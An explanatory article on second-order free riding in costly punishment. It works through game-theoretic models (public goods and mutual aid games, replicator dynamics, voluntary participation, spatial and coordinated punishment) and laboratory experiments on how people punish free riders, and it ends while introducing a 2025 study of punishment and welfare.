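# Second-order free riding in costly punishment, and the remedies of pool punishment and punitive deposits

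## What is second-order free riding?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* defines a free rider as someone who receives a benefit without contributing to its production. Groups often punish free riders by fining them, shunning them or telling them off. Punishing uses up money, effort or goodwill, but when it works the whole group gains, including the members who did not punish. A person can therefore do a fair share of the common work, leave the punishing to others and end up better off than the people who punish. Social scientists call this second-order free riding. It is a problem for every account of cooperation that relies on punishment, because somebody has to be willing to punish.

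Irrigation farmers in the central Murray region of New South Wales, Australia, are an everyday example. From the 1980s, rising watertables threatened to make their land salty and waterlogged. The farmers agreed on district plans that committed them to certain conservation practices, and they gave the irrigation company they jointly own the power to enforce the plans. Marshall (2002), in *From Words to Deeds*, surveyed 235 farm businesses about farmers who made no reasonable attempt to follow the plan. On a nine-point scale with a midpoint of five, the average answer was 3.5 for the likelihood of expressing disappointment to such a farmer, 4.0 for agreement that such farmers should pay a penalty, and 5.3 for losing respect for them. So the farmers disapproved in private more readily than they spoke up, and they were more comfortable with a penalty from the company than with confronting a neighbour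 themselves. One of the plans' coordinators told Marshall that people in the country who alienate a neighbour are "boxed in", because they cannot go a hundred metres and find another.

The survey recorded attitudes, not actual confrontations. Some of the reticence also came from sympathy. One farmer explained that neighbours understood when somebody could not afford the work. Still, anyone in the district who wanted the plan to succeed had reason to hope somebody else would have the awkward conversation.

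### The public goods game and the mutual aid game

Game theorists model situations like this as a public goods game, in which players contribute to a common pool that is multiplied and shared among the whole group. Ozono, Kamijo and Shimizu (2017), in *Punishing second-order free riders before first-order free riders*, ran a typical version in the laboratory. Each of four players received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into the pool. The experimenters multiplied the pool by 1.6 and divided it equally, so each token contributed returned 0.4 of a token to every player, including the contributor. If all four contribute everything, each ends up with 32 tokens. If nobody contributes, each keeps 20. If one player keeps all 20 while the others contribute theirs, that player ends up with 44 and the others with 24 each. Each player therefore earns the most by contributing nothing, even though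 the group earns the most when everyone contributes everything.

The dilemma depends on the size of the group. With a multiplier *r* and *m* players, a contributor gets back the fraction *r*/*m* of what they put in. When the group is smaller than the multiplier, that fraction is above one and contributing pays for itself. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2015), in *The evolution of sanctioning institutions*, closed this loophole by using a mutual aid game, in which a player's multiplied contribution goes only to the other players. Call the contribution *c*, and let *k* be the number of other players who contribute. The payoffs are then:

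- for a contributor, *rck*/(*m* − 1) − *c*
- for a player who does not contribute, *rck*/(*m* − 1)

Contributing costs *c* whatever the others do, so a self-interested player never contributes. Yet if everybody contributes, each player earns (*r* − 1)*c*, compared with nothing if nobody does. Sigmund, De Silva and colleagues (2010) analyse the same game under the name "public goods game" in *Social learning promotes institutions for governing the commons*.

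A player who takes part in either game without contributing is a defector, or first-order free rider.

### Peer punishment in a group of five

A second-order free rider contributes to the common good but does not help pay for punishing defectors. Under peer punishment, individuals fine defectors directly after seeing who contributed. The punished player loses the fine, and the punisher pays a fee to impose it. Models usually make the fine larger than the fee. In *Evolutionary dynamics in public goods games with general frequency-dependent returns* (2026), for example, each punisher contributes to the common good and then fines every defector in the group at a smaller personal cost.

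In this example, five people play the mutual aid game with the values that Zhang and colleagues used. A contribution is 1, the multiplier is 3, and each punisher pays a fee of 0.5 to fine a defector 1. Three players contribute and punish, one contributes but does not punish, and one defects.

Each contribution of 1 becomes 3 and is split among the four other players, who receive 0.75 each. The defector receives 3 from the four contributors, but three of them punish by deducting 1 each, which leaves the defector with 0. Each contributor receives 2.25 from the other three and has paid 1 to contribute, which leaves 1.25. The contributor who does not punish keeps the 1.25, while the three punishers each pay a fee of 0.5 and end with 0.75.

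Defection no longer pays. Had the fifth player contributed, there would have been nobody to fine and everyone would have earned 2. But punishing pays less than standing by, and the difference is exactly the fee. The same arithmetic gives the payoffs for any number of punishers among the four contributors:

| Punishers among the four contributors | Defector earns | Each punisher earns | Each non-punishing contributor earns |
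|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −1 | 0.75 | n/a |
| 3 | 0 | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| 0 | 3 | n/a | 1.25 |

The fifth player can always earn 2 by contributing, so two punishers are enough to make defection the worse choice. With three or four punishers, any one of them could stop punishing and defection would still be deterred. If they all reason this way, nobody punishes and the defector earns 3, as the last row of the table shows.

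Zhang and colleagues deliberately restrict their model so that only contributors can punish, and a punisher must fine every defector in the group. Real people can punish selectively, punish out of spite, or denounce others for what they do themselves.

### How strategies spread

Much of the theory assumes social learning, in which players tend to copy the strategies of those who earn more instead of calculating the best one. In the group of five, the other contributors would want to copy the contributor who doesn't punish. Imitation can also mislead players. With only two punishers left, the defector earns 1 and each punisher earns 0.75, so a punisher who copies higher earners may start defecting, even though the defector would have earned more by contributing.

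Replicator dynamics put this process into equations. A strategy's share of the population grows when it earns more than the average and shrinks when it earns less, at a rate proportional to the difference. Suppose that a large population contains only punishers and defectors, that groups of five form at random, and that the payoffs are those above. Let *x* be the share of punishers. A player then meets 4*x* punishers on average among the four others. Each of them gives a defector 0.75 and fines them 1, so a defector earns −*x*. A punisher receives 3*x*, pays 1 to contribute and pays 2(1 − *x*) in fees, which comes to 5*x* − 3. The share of punishers therefore changes at the rate

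*x*(1 − *x*)(6*x* − 3).

This is positive when *x* is above one half and negative when it is below. A population that starts with 60 percent punishers ends up with only punishers, and one that starts with 40 percent ends up with only defectors. The set of starting populations that lead to a given end state is that state's basin of attraction. Here the two basins meet at one half. A few punishers in a population of defectors will therefore disappear, so even when no one free rides on punishment, punishment can't spread until more than half the population punishes.

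Now suppose the population also includes contributors who do not punish. If *y* is the share of defectors, these contributors out-earn punishers by 2*y*, the fee multiplied by the average number of defectors in the rest of the group. This advantage shrinks as defectors become rarer. Once defectors are gone, both kinds of contributor earn 2, so selection favors neither. Their shares can still change by chance, because people in a finite population come and go and copy one another for reasons unrelated to payoff. Sigmund and colleagues argue that this neutral drift, random change among strategies that earn the same, can reduce the share of punishers until defectors can return. Replicator dynamics leave out drift because they describe a population so large that chance averages out.

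Zhang and colleagues describe the same weakness in terms of classical game theory. A group with no defectors and at least two punishers is in a Nash equilibrium, meaning that nobody can gain by changing strategy alone. But the equilibrium is weak, because a punisher who stops punishing loses nothing. A group of only defectors is in a strict equilibrium, because anyone who starts contributing loses.

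### From selective incentives to the regress

The idea of second-order free riding grew out of an argument about why groups act together. The economist Mancur Olson held in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that rational, self-interested people will not work for a common goal merely because they share it, since they will enjoy the result anyway. Olson thought that large groups that do act rely on selective incentives, which reward individuals who join or punish those who do not. For example, strikers threaten strikebreakers, and an arts fund prints its donors' names in the programme.

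Oliver (1980), in *Rewards and Punishments as Selective Incentives for Collective Action*, observed that Olson had not asked why anyone would spend their own resources to reward or punish others. Everyone benefits when a member's rewards or punishments change other people's behaviour, so providing them is itself a public good and open to free riding. Frohlich and Oppenheimer had made the same point in 1970 and concluded that selective incentives could not matter much. Oliver thought this conclusion was premature, because punishing has different costs and benefits from contributing, and one can be rational where the other is not. In Oliver's model, using an incentive makes sense when the expected gain from other people's changed behaviour is larger than the cost of using it.

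Suppose that the players in the group of five will meet again and that fines can persuade the defector to contribute. Each of the others then gains 0.75 in every later round from the new contribution, so a punisher who secures it by paying a single fee of 0.5 comes out ahead. But two fines are enough to make defection the worse choice, so when three people punish, any one of them could save the 0.5 and the defector would still reform.

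Oliver also found that a reward and a punishment worth the same to the recipient differ in cost to the person providing them. As more people cooperate, the total cost of rewards rises and the total cost of punishments falls. Punishment is therefore cheaper once more than half the group cooperates, and it costs almost nothing when everyone does. This is why it suits goods that need nearly everybody, such as a strike or a vaccination campaign. It is most expensive when cooperation is weakest. With the payoffs above, a lone punisher facing four defectors would pay 2.

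Giving people an incentive to punish leaves a further problem, because somebody has to provide that incentive. Oliver described workplace charity drives that do something like this with rewards, where the organisers give business leaders luncheons and thank them in newspapers so that they will press their employees to give. In a passage that Ostrom quotes in *Governing the Commons* (1990), the social theorist Jon Elster asked why a selfish worker should ostracise colleagues who refuse to join the union. Ostracising them has a downside for that worker, while all the members share the benefits. An incentive to ostracise would solve the problem only by creating a third-order free-rider problem, because somebody would have to punish the people who fail to punish, then the people who fail to do that, and so on.

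Social norms do not obviously solve the problem. *The hidden economy of esteem* traces an argument about this through several decades of social theory. The argument is that if free riding explains why people do not keep the streets clean, it also explains why there is no effective norm against litter, because a norm works only if people uphold it.

Groups do punish, although the regress, taken at face value, implies that they would not. Ostrom, a political scientist who studied how communities manage shared fisheries, pastures and irrigation water, accepted the logic of "dilemmas nested inside dilemmas" but pointed out that some communities had nevertheless written their own rules and monitored one another. In an irrigation system, a farmer whose crops are dying has a strong reason to take water out of turn, and the neighbours have to decide whether to watch for it. Ostrom argued that the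 amount of stealing and watching depends on factors such as the cost of monitoring, the punishment for theft and any reward for catching a thief. *Collective Action and the Second-Order Free-Rider Problem* (Heckathorn, 1989) found that cooperation in sanctioning can be surprisingly robust compared with cooperation in the original task. On this view, hypocrites, who press others to contribute while holding back themselves, may help collective action get started.

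Theorists have proposed three remedies. Second-order punishment fines people who fail to punish. In pool punishment, players pay into a punishment fund before the game, so anyone who has not paid is visible from the start. A punitive deposit is a sum that players pay in advance and get back only if they cooperate and punish as promised. A parallel problem arises in indirect reciprocity, where people help those with a good reputation and refuse those with a bad one. Reputations exist only if somebody observes and judges how others behave, and a person can avoid this effort, called the assessment cost, by relying on other people's judgements.

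## Why does peer punishment break down, and what could hold it up?

Peer punishment can collapse while people are still defecting, because punishers pay fees that other contributors avoid. It can also collapse after everyone contributes, because people willing to punish then earn no more than those who aren't. Either way, defection becomes profitable when too few punishers remain.

In the five-player mutual aid game, where the contribution and the fine are both 1, it takes two punishers to make defection the worse choice. In general, the number of punishers times the fine must exceed what a player saves by defecting. If the fine were 0.4, the group would need three punishers.

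In a large population that forms groups at random, the relevant number is the average. A player meets four others, so the average number of punishers among them exceeds one only if more than a quarter of the population punishes. The threshold is lower in a public goods game, where contributors get part of their own contribution back. Wang, Chen and Szolnoki (2025), in *Evolutionary dynamics in state-feedback public goods games with peer punishment*, give the minimum share of punishers as

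(*n* − *r*)*c* / (*n*(*n* − 1)*β*),

where *n* is the group size, *r* the multiplier, *c* the contribution and *β* the fine. With five players, a multiplier of 3 and a contribution and fine of 1, the minimum is 10 percent. The fee does not appear in the formula. It has no effect on whether defection pays, but it determines how quickly punishers lose ground to other contributors.

### Collapse while people are defecting

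Suppose that 40 percent of a large population punish, 30 percent contribute without punishing and 30 percent defect. With the payoffs of the mutual aid game, a contributor who does not punish earns 1.1 on average, while punishers and defectors both earn 0.5. Punishers are well above the threshold of a quarter, and their fines make defection a bad choice, but it is the contributors who don't punish who gain from this. Under social learning, defectors and punishers become rarer together.

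The gap of 0.6 between the two kinds of contributor narrows as defectors become rarer, but it never reverses. Under replicator dynamics, the ratio of punishers to other contributors therefore falls whenever there are defectors and stays constant when there are none. If the defectors die out while punishers still exceed a quarter of the population, cooperation survives, but with a smaller proportion of punishers than before. Every later outbreak of defection reduces that proportion further.

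### Collapse when nobody defects

Once the defectors are gone, selection favors neither punishers nor people who contribute without punishing, so their shares change by neutral drift. In a population of 99 punishers and one non-punishing contributor, the chance that non-punishers eventually replace punishers is one in 100. Punishment can break down before punishers disappear, and the chance that they fall to a quarter of the population before recovering to 100 percent is one in 75.

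A one-in-75 risk is small, but people who do not punish keep appearing. Drift is as likely to raise the share of punishers as to lower it. While punishers are common, an occasional defector does badly and disappears, but once punishers are rare, a defector earns more than anyone else and defection spreads.

In *Via Freedom to Coercion*, Hauert, Traulsen and colleagues (2007) simulated peer punishment in a population of 100 that played a public goods game in groups of five. Defectors took over in the long run even when everyone started as a punisher. When new strategies appeared only rarely, the population spent nearly all its time with everyone defecting.

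### Why punishers cannot spread when they are rare

Punishers can't easily come back after the collapse. A lone punisher among four defectors loses 3, counting the contribution and the fees, while each of those defectors loses only 0.25 and defectors in other groups lose nothing.

A punisher does better if the group stays together and the fines change people's behaviour. Suppose the fine is slightly above 1, so that a single punisher is enough, and that the four defectors contribute from the second round on. The punisher then earns 2 in every round after the first and is ahead of defectors in unpunished groups by the third. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson studied repeated interactions of this kind in *Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups* (1992). According to Henrich and Boyd's (2001) summary of the result, punishment may increase at first if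 its private benefits exceed its costs, but it cannot go beyond a modest frequency. As punishers become more common, more groups already contain one, and another punisher in such a group pays fees for a change that would have happened anyway.

If the private benefits of punishing do not cover its costs, punishers cannot become established. This is more likely in large groups, because a lone punisher has more people to punish. The same 1992 paper considered strategies that punish people for failing to punish, which can be stable once they are common.

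### Letting people stay out

Hauert and colleagues proposed that punishers can spread if people are free not to take part. In their model, a non-participant receives a safe payoff that is higher than what players earn when everyone defects and lower than what they earn when everyone contributes. When most people contribute, defectors earn more and spread. Once most people defect, staying out earns more, so participation falls. The few who still take part are then in small groups, where contributing can benefit the contributor. With a multiplier of 3, for example, a contribution of 1 in a group of two returns 1.5 to the contributor. Contributors therefore spread again, the groups grow, defection becomes profitable and the cycle repeats.

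Punishers can enter this cycle when there are no defectors to fine. In a population of non-participants, a punisher behaves like any other contributor and has the same chance of taking over. Hauert and colleagues calculated the chance that a single newcomer's strategy takes over the population, using 100 people, groups of five, a multiplier of 3, a contribution and a fine of 1 each, a fee of 0.3 and a safe payoff of 1.

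| Current population | Newcomer | Chance of taking over |
|---|---|---|
| Non-punishing contributors | Defector | 0.08 |
| Defectors | Non-participant | 0.25 |
| Non-participants | Non-punishing contributor | 0.07 |
| Non-participants | Punisher | 0.07 |
| Non-punishing contributors | Punisher | 0.01 |
| Punishers | Non-punishing contributor | 0.01 |

A population of punishers is likely to be replaced only through drift, with probability 0.01. It can arise either through drift or from a population of non-participants, and the second route is seven times as likely. If new strategies appear rarely and each kind is equally likely to appear, the movements in and out of each state must balance in the long run. This makes a population of punishers about five times as common as one of non-punishing contributors. In the full calculation, the population consists of punishers 72 percent of the time,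 non-punishing contributors 14 percent, non-participants 9 percent and defectors 5 percent. Without the option to stay out, it consists of defectors 100 percent of the time.

Voluntary participation lets punishers become established, but it does not stop drift. Punishers still lose their dominance from time to time, and the population goes through another round of defection and withdrawal before they return. Because they return quickly, they dominate most of the time.

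Extending fines to non-participants weakens the system. A lone punisher's chance of taking over a population of non-participants falls from 0.07 to 0.005, and the share of time that punishers prevail falls from 72 to 40 percent. Fining contributors who don't punish makes little difference in this model, because punishers, other contributors and defectors are rarely present at the same time.

Boyd and Mathew (2007), in a commentary on the model, identified three assumptions it depends on. First, people who stay out must also go without the benefit. That is true of a cattle raid, where the raiders keep the cows, but when warriors defend a village, everyone who lives there is safer. Hauert and colleagues themselves name the climate as a public good from which nobody can opt out. Second, staying out must leave people better off than defecting alongside other defectors. If hunters bring meat back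 to camp, someone can tend a garden all day and then scrounge a share, so defectors are at least as well off as people who stay out. Third, two contributors must do as well per person as a large group. That is not true of forts, irrigation works and whale hunts, and Boyd and Mathew point out that such large projects distinguish human cooperation from that of other mammals.

*Joint effects of voluntary participation and group selection* (2022) modeled competition between groups whose members could choose not to participate. Voluntary participation increased cooperation only in fairly large groups and only when the safe payoff for staying out was within a certain range. Above that range, cooperation dropped sharply.

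*Non-participant externalities reshape the evolution of altruistic punishment* (Song, Shen and colleagues, 2025) drops the assumption that non-participants have no effect on participants. A patient who switches to private healthcare, for example, shortens the queue for others, while a leading developer who leaves an open-source project damages it. With a multiplier of 3 and a safe payoff of 1, punishers made up 86 percent of the population in the long run when non-participants had no effect. When each non-participant took 1 away from the public good, punishers fell to 13 percent and non-participants rose to 85 percent.

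Non-participants who benefit participants can be even worse for punishers. With a safe payoff of 0.5 and a benefit of 1 from each non-participant, defectors took over completely. In a group of two defectors and three non-participants, the defectors share a benefit of 3 and earn 1.5 each. Non-participants earn only 0.5, so they can no longer displace defectors, and the cycle that gave punishers a chance to spread stops. When the safe payoff was 1, the same benefit did no harm, and punishers made up 88 percent of the population. Across 10,000 random parameter combinations, the share of punishers almost always stayed close to zero if non-participants had a negative payoff.

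### Competition between groups

Robert Boyd and three co-authors argued in *The Evolution of Altruistic Punishment* (2003) that competition between groups can sustain punishment. Groups with many punishers cooperate more, so they do better than other groups. When punishers are common, they earn only slightly less than other contributors, so a modest group advantage is enough to make up the difference. In the mutual aid game, a punisher's disadvantage is only 0.02 when 1 percent of the population defects. Ordinary contributors would need a much larger group advantage, because they earn 1 less than unpunished defectors however many defectors there are.

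For this to work, groups have to stay different from one another. If people moved between groups or copied other groups so freely that every group had the same mix of behavior, no group would have an advantage. Defectors also have to be rare, but some people defect by mistake or because they lack the means to contribute, and each of them adds to the burden on punishers.

Group competition also does not explain how any group first came to have many punishers. Hauert and colleagues raise this objection to models in which punishment is stable only once it is the prevailing norm, including models in which people copy whatever is most common. Such conformity can outweigh a small loss in earnings, but it works against punishers when they are rare.

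Competition between groups offers an explanation for why punishment should support cooperation in particular. *Culture and group-functional punishment behaviour* (2022) points out that punishment can stabilise nearly any behaviour, including food taboos, clothing customs and harmful practices such as female genital cutting. Competition then favours the groups whose norms are useful. It need not involve war or extinction, since people may also imitate successful groups or move to them.

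In an experiment, Rebers and Koopmans (2012), in *Altruistic Punishment and Between-Group Competition*, found that people were more willing to punish defectors when their group was competing with another, while punishment of cooperators did not change. This fits the theory that group competition produced the behaviour, but evidence of how people behave today cannot show whether it did. Krasnow, Delton and colleagues (2015), in *Group Cooperation without Group Selection*, argue that modest punishment can produce a good deal of cooperation without selection between groups.

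### Punishing only when enough others join in

The punishers described so far fine every defector they meet, regardless of how many others will join in. Boyd, Gintis and Bowles (2010), in *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare*, considered this unrealistic. Ethnographic studies describe people who gossip first, find out whether others agree and punish together. So in their model, each punisher first pays a cost to signal that they are willing to punish, and goes ahead only if enough others have signalled too. Otherwise the punisher defects like everybody else and loses only the cost of the signal.

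In the model, the total cost of punishing a defector also falls as the number of punishers grows. In the main version, four punishers each pay a sixteenth of what a lone punisher would pay, so together they pay a quarter as much.

Groups have 18 members and stay together for 25 rounds on average. A punisher does better than a non-punisher only in a group with exactly the required number of punishers, where punishment would stop if any of them dropped out. In a group with fewer, the signal achieves nothing. In a group with more, any one of them could have left the punishing to the others and enjoyed the same cooperation. The same is true of the five-player game, where two punishers are both needed but any one of three could drop out without ending punishment. As punishers become more common, so do groups with a surplus, until the advantage of punishing disappears and the population settles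 on a mixture of punishers and non-punishers.

Second-order free riders are part of that mixture. Boyd, Gintis and Bowles introduced a strategy that contributes when enough people have signalled but never punishes. It replaced the non-punishers who contributed only after being fined, and then coexisted with the punishers, whose share stayed about the same. Free riding doesn't destroy punishment in this model because punishing becomes advantageous again once too many people free ride.

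Punishers still have trouble spreading when they are rare. If groups form at random, a rare punisher is nearly always alone, gives up some payoff to send a signal that nobody answers, and does worse than the rest. Rare punishers can spread only if they meet one another more often than by chance. Boyd, Gintis and Bowles used a relatedness of 0.07, a rough estimate for human foraging groups. Punishers who required no more than three others to join them could then spread if the total benefit of a contribution was four times its cost, but not if it was only twice the cost. When punishment required four punishers in a group of 18, groups achieved about two thirds of the greatest possible gain.

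The results depend heavily on the total cost of punishing a defector falling as more people join in. Otherwise, punishers would have to be much more common before punishment became stable. The signal also has to be costly enough to deter people from announcing that they will punish, which helps scare others into contributing, and then leaving the work to someone else.

Baum and Richerson (2025), in *Cultural evolution in the laboratory*, tested whether people can learn this coordination. Ten undergraduates played ten rounds of a public goods game and could write messages to one another. The effect of a punishment depended on how many of them chose to punish. Each group then left written advice for the next. In a second experiment, some members stayed on instead. Coordinated punishment developed over these generations. Because the students could exchange messages and inherit advice, the experiment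 is a better test of stability and learning than of how rare punishers get started among strangers.

### Punishing neighbours

All the models above let anyone meet anyone, apart from some assortment. Outcomes change when people interact only with those around them. Helbing, Szolnoki and colleagues (2010), in *Punish, but not too hard*, placed players on a square grid, where each plays in five overlapping groups of five and occasionally copies a neighbour, usually one who earns more. With the multiplier set at 3.8, some contributors can survive without punishment by clustering together, but defectors survive as well.

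From a random start, defectors spread almost everywhere, leaving small islands of contributors. At first an island may contain both punishers and non-punishers. In its interior, with no defectors nearby, the two earn the same, so random drift decides which kind takes over. Because the islands are small, each soon contains only one kind, and the two kinds no longer compete directly. Each kind borders only defectors, and punishers hold their borders better. Defectors overrun the islands of non-punishers, and punishers then move into that territory.

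Drift and defectors bring down punishers in a well-mixed population, but both help them here. Drift separates punishers from second-order free riders, and defectors eliminate the free riders. *Evolutionary Establishment of Moral and Double Moral Standards through Spatial Interactions* (2010), a companion paper by the same team, found that punishers benefit if defectors remain for a while. When the fine is very high relative to the fee, defectors disappear early. Punishers are the majority by then, so they still win eventually, but only by drift, which takes extremely long. A small rate of random strategy changes speeds this up by supplying new defectors.

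The result requires a large enough fine and a limited set of neighbours. In *Punish, but not too hard*, with a fee of 0.1, defectors disappeared only when the fine passed about 0.33, where the fine is the total a defector loses in one group if all four others punish. With low fines and a low multiplier, defectors eliminate everyone else. Changing the group size or the shape of the network made little difference within reasonable limits, but punishers can no longer escape second-order free riders once everybody mixes with everybody.

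Helbing and colleagues also replaced the honest punishers with defectors who punish other defectors, like the hypocrites in Heckathorn's work. These punishing defectors can survive alongside contributors only if the fee for punishing is below about 0.095. Raising the fine helps at first but backfires beyond a certain level, because punishing defectors also fine each other. With very high fines they die out, and the population ends up exactly as it would have without punishment.

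*Context-sensitive norm enforcement reduces sanctioning costs in spatial public goods games* (Lee, Cleveland and Szolnoki, 2025) tests two kinds of punisher on the grid, in separate versions of the model. The first kind doubles both the fine and the fee when at least half of a group contributes, and the second doubles both when fewer than half do. With a multiplier of 2.5 and a fee of 0.4, defectors lost their dominance at a fine of about 0.46 in the first version and 0.54 in the second. The first kind of punisher spends little where defectors are too numerous to convert and concentrates on the borders, where converting one defector makes it easier to convert the next.

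Lee and colleagues measured the 15 percent difference between two opposite rules for escalation, with ordinary punishers present under both, though they describe it as a saving compared with uniform punishment. When the fee rose above about 0.7, defectors won under either rule.

### Returns that rise with cooperation

Boyd and Mathew's complaint about economies of scale suggests something else that may help sustain peer punishment. If a project becomes more productive as more people join, contributing becomes less of a sacrifice and fewer punishers are needed. Wang and colleagues examined this by letting the multiplier rise with the share of contributors, either in the whole population or in the player's own group.

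With five players, a contribution of 1, a fine of 0.1 and a constant multiplier of 3.5, the formula at the start of this section requires 75 percent of the population to be punishers. If the multiplier instead rises with the share of the whole population that contributes, reaching 4.5 when everyone does, 25 percent is enough. If it rises in the same way with contributions in the player's own group, full cooperation is stable without any punishers. In a group where everybody contributes, each contribution of 1 returns 1.06 to the person who made it, so nobody gains by defecting.

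This reduces second-order free riding but doesn't eliminate it. In both versions, punishers still earn less than other contributors whenever anyone defects, but the population can lose more punishers before cooperation breaks down. A population in which everyone defects remains stable however the multiplier varies, because a lone contributor gets too little back. Rising returns therefore make cooperation easier to maintain and allow more starting populations to reach it, but a few punishers among defectors still can't establish it.

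*Evolutionary dynamics in public goods games with general frequency-dependent returns* reaches a more favorable result for a finite population, with a multiplier that can depend in any way on the numbers of contributors and punishers in the group. If payoffs only weakly influence whom people copy and new strategies appear rarely, the multiplier affects each strategy's long-run average share only through its values in groups made up entirely of non-punishing contributors and groups made up entirely of punishers. A higher multiplier in groups of punishers can make up for a high fee. If the two multipliers are equal, punishers are more common on average than other contributors whenever the fine exceeds the fee.

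That advantage is small, at two percentage points with 100 people, groups of five, a fine of 0.1, a fee of 0.01 and the paper's standard strength of selection. It also depends on the assumption that new strategies appear so rarely that the population never contains more than two at once. Second-order free riders do better than punishers only when there are defectors to punish, and under this assumption the three are never present together.

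## How much do people leave punishment to others?

Social learning should favor contributors who don't pay to punish. In experiments with real money, many people pay anyway, even to punish someone they will never meet again. How much they pay depends on group size and on what each member gains from cooperation.

### Paying to punish strangers

Much of this research builds on *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 1999), in which 112 students played the four-person public goods game that Ozono and colleagues later used, with 20 tokens a round and a return of 0.4 per token. Everyone played ten rounds without punishment and ten with it. In the punishment rounds, students saw what each member had contributed and could assign up to ten points to anyone in the group. Each point cut the recipient's earnings for that round by a tenth. The first two points cost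 the punisher 1 token each, and later points cost more, so ten points cost 30 tokens in total.

If people cared only about money and expected the same of everyone else, they would never buy a punishment point. Nobody would expect to be punished, so nobody would contribute.

The students contributed much more when they could punish each other. In groups whose members changed every round, contributions averaged 3.7 tokens without punishment and 11.5 with it. In groups that stayed together, the averages were 7.5 and 17. In the last round, most students without punishment contributed nothing, while more than four fifths of those in fixed groups with punishment contributed all 20 tokens.

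Students in fixed groups had a financial reason to punish. When they punished somebody who had held tokens back, that person contributed more in the next round in 89 percent of cases, by 4.6 tokens on average. The increase was worth 1.8 tokens to each member of the group, which could cover the cost of a point or two of punishment. In the changing groups, people also contributed more after being punished, but by then the punisher was in another group and other people got the benefit.

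Changing groups left a small chance of meeting the same person again, so Fehr and Gächter ran two more sessions in which nobody met anyone twice. These students punished low contributors about as heavily as those in the earlier sessions, and they still did so in the last round. Sigmund (2007) summarises a second experiment, which Fehr and Gächter published in 2002. Groups first played six rounds without punishment, and contributions fell. They then played six rounds with punishment, and contributions quickly rose, even when players knew they would never meet again.

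In the Zurich experiment, high contributors did most of the punishing, mainly of people who contributed less than the rest. In fixed groups, a student who contributed at least 14 tokens less than the average of the other members received 6.8 punishment points and lost about two thirds of the round's earnings.

Fehr and Gächter attribute this behavior to anger. They asked 33 other students to imagine meeting a group member who had contributed 2 tokens when everyone else had contributed between 14 and 18. On a scale from 1 to 7, the students rated their anger at 5.7 on average. The average was 3.8 when the others had contributed only 3 to 7 tokens. Although the students only imagined the encounter, their ratings match the way the players punished, which also depended on how far somebody fell short of the group.

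The experiment was a weak test of whether second-order free riding spreads. Students saw what others had contributed but never learned who had paid to punish, so they could not copy a contributor who saved money by not punishing. Ten rounds may also be too few for punishment to decline.

### Punishing in larger groups

If people leave punishment to others, each person should punish less when more people could do it. Psychologists have found a similar pattern in emergencies, where bystanders are less likely to help a stranger when many others could help.

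In *Punishing free-riders*, Carpenter (2006) looked for the same effect among 735 students, who played in groups of five or ten that changed every round, under much the same rules as in Zurich. Each franc (the experiment's currency) returned either 0.375 or 0.75 francs to every member. After adjusting for how much others contributed, Carpenter estimated that people in groups of ten spent about 2.5 francs less on punishing than people in groups of five. Average spending was 2.8 francs. Actual spending fell by less than the estimate, which comes from a statistical model that treats people who spent nothing as if they might have wanted to spend even less.

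For each type of group, Carpenter estimated how many points a player received for contributing nothing when everyone could punish everyone else. Dividing that total by the number of other members gives each one's average share.

| Return per franc | Group size | Points received by a defector | Points per other member |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.375 | 5 | 4.3 | 1.1 |
| 0.375 | 10 | 7.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 5.3 | 1.3 |
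| 0.75 | 10 | 7.3 | 0.8 |

Each member punished the defector less in groups of ten than in groups of five, by about a fifth when the return was low and two fifths when it was high. The defector still received more punishment points in total because there were nine possible punishers instead of four. Contributions were no lower in the larger groups. Moderate contributors did benefit from members punishing less, because they received fewer points in the larger groups.

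The economist Marco Casari pointed out in 2005 that the same fee bought a larger fine in the larger groups, because punishment points took away a percentage of earnings and earnings were higher there. This may have encouraged people in groups of ten to punish more than they otherwise would have.

How much of the group each player could monitor mattered more than the group's size. Carpenter also ran versions in which players could monitor and punish only half of the other members, or only one. Contributions were nearly as high when players could punish half of the others as when they could punish everyone, but when they could punish only one, contributions were no higher than without punishment.

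*Group Size, Coordination, and the Effectiveness of the Punishment Mechanism* (Xu, Cadsby and colleagues, 2011) compared groups of four with groups of 40, using 560 students in Hangzhou. The fine was three times the fee in all groups. In groups of four, each token contributed returned 0.4 tokens to every member, or 1.6 in total. Some groups of 40 had the same return per member, so each token produced 16 for the group. In others, the return per member was only 0.04, which kept the group total at 1.6.

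The table gives tokens per person over ten rounds, averaged over groups that played with punishment first and groups that played with it second. Low contributors are those in the bottom quarter of their group in a given round.

| Group size | Return per token | Extra contributions with punishment | Spent on punishing | Low contributors punished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.4 | 54 | 8 | 64% |
| 40 | 0.4 | 54 | 30 | 73% |
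| 40 | 0.04 | 35 | 9 | 41% |

When the return was the same, punishment raised contributions by as much in groups of 40 as in groups of four, but it took more than three times the spending. Xu and colleagues attribute this to poor coordination. Three people who want to punish one low contributor all have the same target. When 30 people choose among ten low contributors without knowing whom the others will punish, they fine some more than necessary and others not at all. So a low contributor can escape punishment even when everyone is willing to pay to punish.

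People in the groups of 40 with the high return spent more tokens on punishment than people in the groups of four, but less money. Xu and colleagues paid one yuan for every 21 tokens in the groups of four and for every 150 tokens in these larger groups. The average person spent about 0.40 yuan on punishing in a group of four and 0.20 yuan in a group of 40. People in the larger groups were therefore more willing to punish relative to what a player could save by not contributing, which was the same number of tokens in both, but less willing when spending is measured in yuan. The results for 40 people come from only six groups for each return.

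### When punishment costs more than it brings in

Punishment can raise contributions and still leave a group poorer, because the punisher's fee and the punished member's fine both reduce earnings. In the first round of the Zurich experiment, groups earned about 40 percent less with punishment than without it. Groups with fixed membership were earning more with punishment by the fourth round, but groups with changing membership took until the ninth.

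In *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025) varied 14 features of the game at once to find out when punishment makes groups better off. They recruited 7,100 people online and tested 360 versions of the game, with groups of two to 20 members playing for up to 30 rounds. The features included whether players could chat, whether they could reward one another, whether they saw each other's earnings and how much a fine cost. Each version with punishment had an otherwise identical counterpart without it.

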